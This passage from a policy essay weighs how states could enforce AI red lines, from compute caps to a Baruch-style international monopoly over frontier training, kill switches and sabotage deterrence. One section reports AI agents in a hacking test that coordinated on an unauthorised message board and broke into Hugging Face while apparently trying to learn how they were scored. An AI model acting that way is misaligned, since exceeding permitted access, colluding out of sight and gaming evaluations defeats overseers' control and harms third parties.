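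Compliance is a bigger obstacle. The essay proposes requiring developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, even when users try to trick them. It acknowledges that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models. If governments adopted this rule and applied it strictly, every country with a leading AI company would immediately be in breach. One reply to Carpenter's question about Syria was that governments rarely punish an offence they commit themselves, and the same reasoning would apply here.

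### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline in the Global Call, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines, though they had agreed on several weaker things.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate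 and proportionate to the risk", a qualification that could be used to justify almost any refusal. Their firmest commitment was to have a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training. The declaration does not ban any kind of AI or set a numerical limit.

After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

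Trump and Xi did apparently agree on one limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US treasury secretary's account that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human being. This is a prohibition in form, and it extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But governments could disagree about which operations are "major", and a human could be "involved" by choosing every target or by approving a plan that a machine had written. Neither government could easily check whether the other had complied.

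Autonomous weapons appear on many lists of red lines, and diplomats have made a little progress on them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

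At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). So diplomats were still looking for the kind of line that the Global Call had sought by then.

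### Two incidents without an agreed rule

Two events in 2026 show how governments reacted to alarming conduct when they had no such line. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

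OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the break-in was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A graded standard may be enough for California, because a single court can decide what safeguards were adequate. Foreign governments, however, had no agreed rule they could accuse anyone of breaking.

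Most of the proposed lines would not have helped them much. The agents were running, not being trained, so a cap on training compute would not have applied. A ban on losing control of AI might have applied, but OpenAI could have replied that it had set the agents a hacking task and they had attacked the wrong target. A narrower rule against AI systems breaking into computers outside a test would have been much clearer, and the victim could have confirmed the breach. Even then, other states would have had to decide whether to punish a country for an accident at one of its companies. Chayes and Chayes would probably have recommended helping to fix the problem.

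The other event was a dispute between governments over distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

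The Americans therefore had to complain about the scale of something that developers do routinely. Eighteen days after the accusation, Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit by announcing the channel for AI incidents. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington had already restricted chip sales for years for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much distillation contributed to the decision. Countries that benefit from cheap Chinese models would have little reason to join in a penalty. A treaty that banned distillation would make a breach clearer, but it would also outlaw an ordinary way of making small, inexpensive models.

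### Training outside one authorised body

Another approach is to draw the line by who trains a model instead of how much compute they use. If governments gave one jointly run body the sole right to train frontier AI, any other frontier project would be a breach, however careful its safeguards. Scher and colleagues do not propose this. Their draft leaves data centres in private hands and allows some training under supervision, but it says that unauthorised development beyond its limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A government that broke the limits could not use the defence that Iran used for years about enrichment, that its purpose was harmless.

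This rule differs in kind from a cap because whether someone had permission is a yes-or-no question. But it still has to define frontier training, which requires a number. That number matters less if the agreement leaves a wide gap between what everyone may do and what would be dangerous. Suppose outsiders may train models only up to 10²² FLOP and a dangerous model takes at least 10²⁵ (the second figure is invented). A violator would have to exceed the limit a thousandfold to gain much, and an estimate of the compute used that was wrong by a factor of ten would still reveal the breach. The violator could approach 10²⁵ in small steps, but each step would be plainly illegal. For much the same reason, states in the two-witness model can enforce a scale with a few widely spaced grades.

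Schelling noticed that engineers had filled the gap between conventional and nuclear explosives with ever smaller nuclear bombs. Governments could create a gap in AI training by banning training runs between the ordinary and dangerous scales, but it would not last indefinitely. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, a thousandfold gap would close in a little over six years. The ban would still explicitly forbid the dangerous model, but other states would no longer be able to detect anyone building it. A monopoly would therefore also need limits on research, or at least a way to revise its definitions.

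As long as frontier training needs large numbers of chips, other states can look for the data centres that house them. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. An undeclared one would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was illegal because of its location. A declared one would be harder to police, because a country could use the same chips to run old models or train a new one. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as count them.

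Exceptions could also blur this line. The draft allows the technical body to authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A government that wanted a frontier model could describe it as a medical one, much as India called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion. The authorised body could remove that excuse by doing all large-scale training itself, including for medicine, but researchers everywhere would then have to wait for it to take up their projects.

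Countries had also refrained from using nuclear weapons for decades before anyone called non-use a taboo, and frontier training has no comparable history of restraint. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and American and Chinese companies openly train new ones as part of their normal business. Establishing a monopoly would first require persuading the two strongest countries to stop, and until they did, another national project would look normal.

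## Would an international monopoly over frontier AI make states more willing to act?

Governments have considered a monopoly of this kind before, over atomic energy. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control it. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, drew up the plan. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

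### The 1946 plan

A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which a country can use in bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated this as the main difficulty and concluded that inspection alone could not reliably stop countries from diverting the plutonium. It proposed that only an international agency should mine uranium, run such reactors or carry out any other activity that is a major step towards a bomb. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be in breach even if it wanted the uranium for power stations. The mine itself would be a "red light", so other governments would not have to wait for evidence of the country's plans. One of the report's criteria was that such signals should come early enough to leave time for a response.

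The consultants also wanted the agency to do research and run plants itself. They thought an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and good scientists would not want to work for it.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the idea of a monopoly and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance and to prevent any country from vetoing them in the Security Council. He thought punishment had to be quick because a country that seized one of the agency's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

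Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had opposed the penalties as politically unworkable. They thought the plan could warn governments of a violation but could not guarantee how those governments would respond. One consultant imagined a country called Ruritania expelling the agency's staff and seizing a plant. Ruritania would need about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other members would go to war with it. He seems to have assumed that they would be willing to fight.

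Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then arrange controls. He refused to give up the veto. The Americans would not destroy their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

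Compromise on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Since the agency proposed in the plan was never created, nobody found out whether governments would have gone to war over an illegal mine.

### Proposals for an AI monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the closest equivalent for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do.) Their consortium would be the only body allowed to train models above a set compute limit, which they suggested should be 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs. They would also check one another's compliance and refuse to sell AI chips to countries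 that stayed out or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose no enforcement beyond these export controls, and they state that they do not address the rules needed to enforce the ban or whether it is politically feasible. A second version of the consortium, in *Taking control* (2023), would also have to stop others from developing advanced AI illegally.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is more specific, though its author calls it work in progress. The paper bases its project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States and eight of its allies and partners, though China and others could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. A country that stayed out but agreed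 not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". It would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that neither joined nor agreed not to train frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

A monopoly over frontier AI lets the international project partly punish violators itself, because it can cut off their access to its models without asking anyone to send troops. But losing access would matter least to a country that is about to have its own frontier model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves enforcement to future work.

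If an international project excluded China, a Chinese frontier project might also not count as a violation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies, and rejects a joint American-Chinese project as "neither feasible nor desirable". If China had never agreed to stop, its own project would compete with the partnership without breaching an agreement. The allies might still want to stop it, but they could not accuse China of breaking a promise.

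A monopoly could also come after a general ban. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that everyone outside such a project would stay under the old limits, and warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

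### Enforcing a ban without a monopoly

The treaties that would simply ban dangerous training include more provisions for enforcement. The If Anyone Builds It website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the MIRI draft and has the same compute limits. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A fifteen-member council then decides by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on it but no veto. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

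These protective actions include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A single member may take them without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it should try measures such as sanctions first. It must announce what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate. The clause also covers countries that never joined or have withdrawn.

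A promise not to retaliate largely avoids the problem of joint punishment, because one determined state can act while the others only have to stay out of its way. It could also make a joint response easier. In the two-witness model, the punishment cutoff is 0.67 when a state gets 4 from acting together and nothing from acting alone. If the promise raised the payoff from acting alone to 2, the cutoff would fall to 0.5. But a state would most need this promise from the country it is punishing, which has already broken the treaty and so is unlikely to keep its word.

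The clause also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a government could bomb a rival's data centre on poor evidence and face only a review. Scher and colleagues describe a more cautious sequence, in which a coalition starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and disrupts the project only if necessary. Keep the Future Human, a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would create an agency like the IAEA and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not sign.

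States might deter one another without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They compared this to nuclear deterrence and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. A state could begin with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs, and escalate to attacking its data centres. Each state would act for its own safety, so states would not need to form a coalition.

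Critics object that it is unclear what would trigger sabotage. When an American company trains a larger model to sell to businesses, Beijing may see a bid for dominance where Washington sees ordinary commerce. If China sabotages the project early, it attacks something that companies in both countries do every year, but if it waits until the project's purpose is obvious, it may be too late. The uncertainty also weakens deterrence, because a government can avoid crossing a rival's line only if it knows roughly where that line is.

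*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether states should write the red lines of such a regime into agreements. It favours agreements that define which AI capabilities are of concern, and others that discourage secret projects. One suggestion is to prohibit data centres in bunkers or on submarines. A breach of that ban would be a much better trigger for action than a "bid for dominance", because governments would not have to agree about anyone's ambitions. A monopoly would go further and make every frontier project outside it a trigger.

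### How good would the evidence have to be?

Suppose the treaty is in force and two states suspect that an undeclared data centre is training a frontier model. As in the chemical weapons example, each has its own evidence, and each will join in punishing the owner only if it is at least 67% confident that the other has also concluded there was a breach. The table shows how confident a state would be of this once its own evidence pointed to a breach.

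| Share of suspected sites that are real breaches | Chance that a state's evidence is wrong | Confidence that the other state agrees | Can they punish together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 79% | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | No |
| 2% | 5% | 30% | No |

The percentages are invented for illustration. Under a monopoly, the states would only have to judge whether someone was training a frontier model without permission, rather than whether the safeguards were adequate. If that cut their error rate from 10% to 5%, it would be just enough to make joint punishment possible.

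The last row is more worrying. Only 200 of 10,000 suspected sites would be real breaches. One state's evidence would point to 190 of them, but also to 490 innocent sites. The other state would share only about 205 of those 680 alarms. At this low rate of violations, each state's evidence would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time before they could act together.

A monopoly could raise or lower the share of alarms that point to real breaches. It would make large undeclared data centres illegal, so there would be fewer innocent ones to cause false alarms. But if the treaty deterred most violators, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false, and states might find it harder to act together on the rare real breach.

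Sharing evidence can fix this. Suppose the joint body inspects the site first, with the same 5% error rate, and tells both states that it has found a breach. Even if only 2% of suspected sites involve real breaches, both states now put the chance of a breach at 28%. If one state's own evidence then also points to a breach, that state is 84% confident that the other's does too, which is well above the cutoff.

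A public verdict could be simpler still, because neither state would need evidence of its own if each trusted the other to follow the inspectors. However, 72% of positive inspections in this example would be false alarms, so states that acted together on a single one would usually be wrong. The joint body would need to repeat its inspections, or use much more accurate ones, before it announced a verdict that might lead to an attack.

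The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has some provisions that could make states more willing to act. When its agency decides that a declared training run breaks the rules, it must give every member enough information to judge for itself. If a secret site is suspected, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. That should make the inspectors' findings harder to dismiss, but it also lets the accused delay the inspection.

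### A small run near the limit

The monopoly would be least convincing where work is hard to classify as safe or dangerous. Lilienthal's group expected this problem, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes drawing the line in the middle of that range as one of the most difficult tasks. Baruch also admitted that the line was "not hard and fast" and that the agency would have to keep revising it.

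Suppose an international consortium bans others from training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a university miscalculates and uses 1.1 × 10²⁴. It has broken the rule, but its model is hardly different from a legal one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁴. Most governments would not impose sanctions, and they would probably be right. But if they do nothing, another laboratory may try 1.3 × 10²⁴, and the ban starts to weaken like any other numerical threshold.

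Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits on training as a partial solution. Training above the lower limit would require close monitoring, and training above the higher one would be illegal. A laboratory that slightly exceeded the lower limit by mistake would not have done anything dangerous, and the authorities could respond with a fine or an inspection. A laboratory that reached the higher limit would have passed through the whole monitored range, so it could hardly claim that the violation was an accident.

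That range would have to be wide, and better algorithms would keep narrowing it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this progress as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap between permitted and dangerous training would close in about twenty months, compared with roughly six years at threefold a year.

### A private company

If a company trains an illegal model, the company has clearly broken the rule, but it is not clear that its government has. *If Anyone Builds It* makes each government responsible for everyone in its territory and requires it to report and stop any illegal training run it discovers. If the government does so, other states have nothing to punish, and its own police have dealt with a problem that might otherwise have needed a coalition.

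The case is harder if the government says it is investigating, because other states would then have to decide how long an honest investigation should take, which is a matter of degree, like the length of a transition after a coup. A deadline would help. The draft gives a country 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site once the council has called for an inspection. If the government still kept them out after that, it would have committed a separate and fairly clear breach.

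A company could also avoid having a single site. Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each legal by itself. If the clusters were in five countries, each government could say that most of the work had happened elsewhere.

### A breach by the United States or China

The two leading countries in AI would be the hardest to punish. Suppose the United States broke the ban and threatened to retaliate against anyone who imposed sanctions on it. If a state that acted alone expected a payoff of -4 instead of 0, the punishment cutoff would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, so even the states in the first row of the table, which are 79% confident in each other, would not act.

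The voting rules could also protect a powerful violator. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a council of only the United States and China, so either could presumably block a decision against itself. In Forethought's project, countries would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to defeat any motion to condemn it. This amounts to the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Forethought proposes 52% because it thinks the United States would probably not join on worse terms.

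The fifteen-member council in the If Anyone Builds It draft could condemn either country by majority vote. That would at least produce a public verdict, but other governments would still have to act on it. The EU's finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany over their deficits, even though neither country had threatened anyone.

China would have a stronger reason to respond to an American breach than most states have to enforce a treaty, because it might think its survival was at risk. It could resume frontier training without waiting for a coalition. Resuming training is one of Iklé's restorative measures, and it would deter the United States only if China could catch up. If the United States were several months ahead and needed only a few more months to build superintelligence, resuming training would not restore the balance.

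### A breach by the host

The country that hosts the joint body's computers could seize them. This would be about as clear as a violation can be. Baruch put the seizure of an atomic plant on his list of offences, and Lilienthal's group thought interference with one would be the clearest possible sign of danger. But seizing the computers would also give the host the most advanced AI in the world in a single day, which could make this one of the hardest violations to punish.

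Designers have therefore tried to make a response possible without much political will. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries to maintain a strategic balance between them. Forethought would place half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them into parts, which nobody could use unless two thirds of the founding members agreed.

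One government could use a kill switch on its own, so it would not need to be 67% sure that others would act too. But it would have to act before the host disabled the switches, and switching off the data centres would deprive its own citizens of the project's services. A host that moved slowly might never provoke a government into doing this. The United States could use its 52% of the votes to appoint friendly managers and change the security rules a little at a time, without seizing anything. Forethought's proposal would require a two-thirds majority for major decisions, including the release of models, but members might disagree about which decisions were major.

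Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. A small country would be much easier to punish than the United States, and probably less tempted to seize the facility. The danger would then come from a larger country attacking or pressuring the host, so the host would need a strong guarantee from the other members.

### A project that finishes first

Baruch worried about a country that could make a bomb in twelve months. A country with the chips could train a dangerous AI model much faster. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at half speed, would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and one with 100,000 would take a little over two days. The If Anyone Builds It draft would give the accused state five days to prepare its explanation, which is longer than the larger data centre would need to finish training. Economic sanctions usually take months to hurt,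 even when governments impose them quickly, as they did against Russia in 2022.

Once the violator finished training the model, it would be too late to undo the violation. Barnett points out that the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government might promise to delete an illegal model, but it could not prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Running the model would also take far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters everywhere. Other states might also be afraid to punish a country that had just acquired a powerful new AI system, just as they hesitate to confront a nuclear power.

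The 1946 plan dealt with this by making the early steps illegal, so governments would see an illegal mine long before there was a bomb. An AI treaty can do the same with chips, because a violator that started without any would need months to acquire thousands of them and build a data center. Other states could act during that time even if the training itself took only a few weeks.

This works much less well if countries keep large data centres to run older models. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that a country could convert these to illegal training before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would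 be enough. But this relies on political will to make up for the short warning time, which also makes it harder for a coalition to form.

Under a strict monopoly, the joint body could be the only one to control large clusters. Most countries would then be far from being able to train a frontier model. The host country would be the closest, which makes the kill switches more important.

### Is a monopoly better than a plain ban?

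The best argument for a monopoly is that a government that trained its own frontier model could not excuse the project by calling it safe. It would have to deny that the project existed or claim that it fell below the limit, and both are easier to check than a claim about safety. On the figures used here, that could determine whether states respond jointly.

But most of this advantage comes from banning national projects, not from having a joint one. A treaty that forbids everyone to train frontier models is at least as clear. It may be clearer, because it has no exceptions and no one could disguise an illegal project as work for the joint body.

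A joint body would do more to strengthen the response to violations than to clarify the rule. It could withhold benefits from violators, and members that shared in those benefits would stand to lose if a rival project succeeded. Even a country far from the violator would therefore have a reason to care, which is missing under most treaties. The body would also have its own expertise. Lilienthal's group argued about atomic energy that researchers who build the technology are more likely than inspectors to recognise a new way of evading the rules.

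The same interests could make the body's verdicts less believable. If it sold access to the only frontier models, it would profit from condemning a competitor, and if the United States held most of the votes, the body would remind other governments of Molotov's complaint. Some governments might sympathise with a country that built its own model because it distrusted the joint project. They would agree that the country had broken the rule but not that it deserved punishment. Like the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, they might then stop enforcing the body's rulings.

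Giving the power to judge violations to a separate agency would reduce this conflict of interest, though the agency would have to borrow experts from the joint body or train its own. Sharing the votes and profits more widely would also help, but it might drive away the United States, and the monopoly could not exist without it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept even a ban. If both came to believe that any outside project might kill everyone, they would have a strong motive to stop one under either arrangement, and a clear rule would mainly help them recognize early enough when to act.
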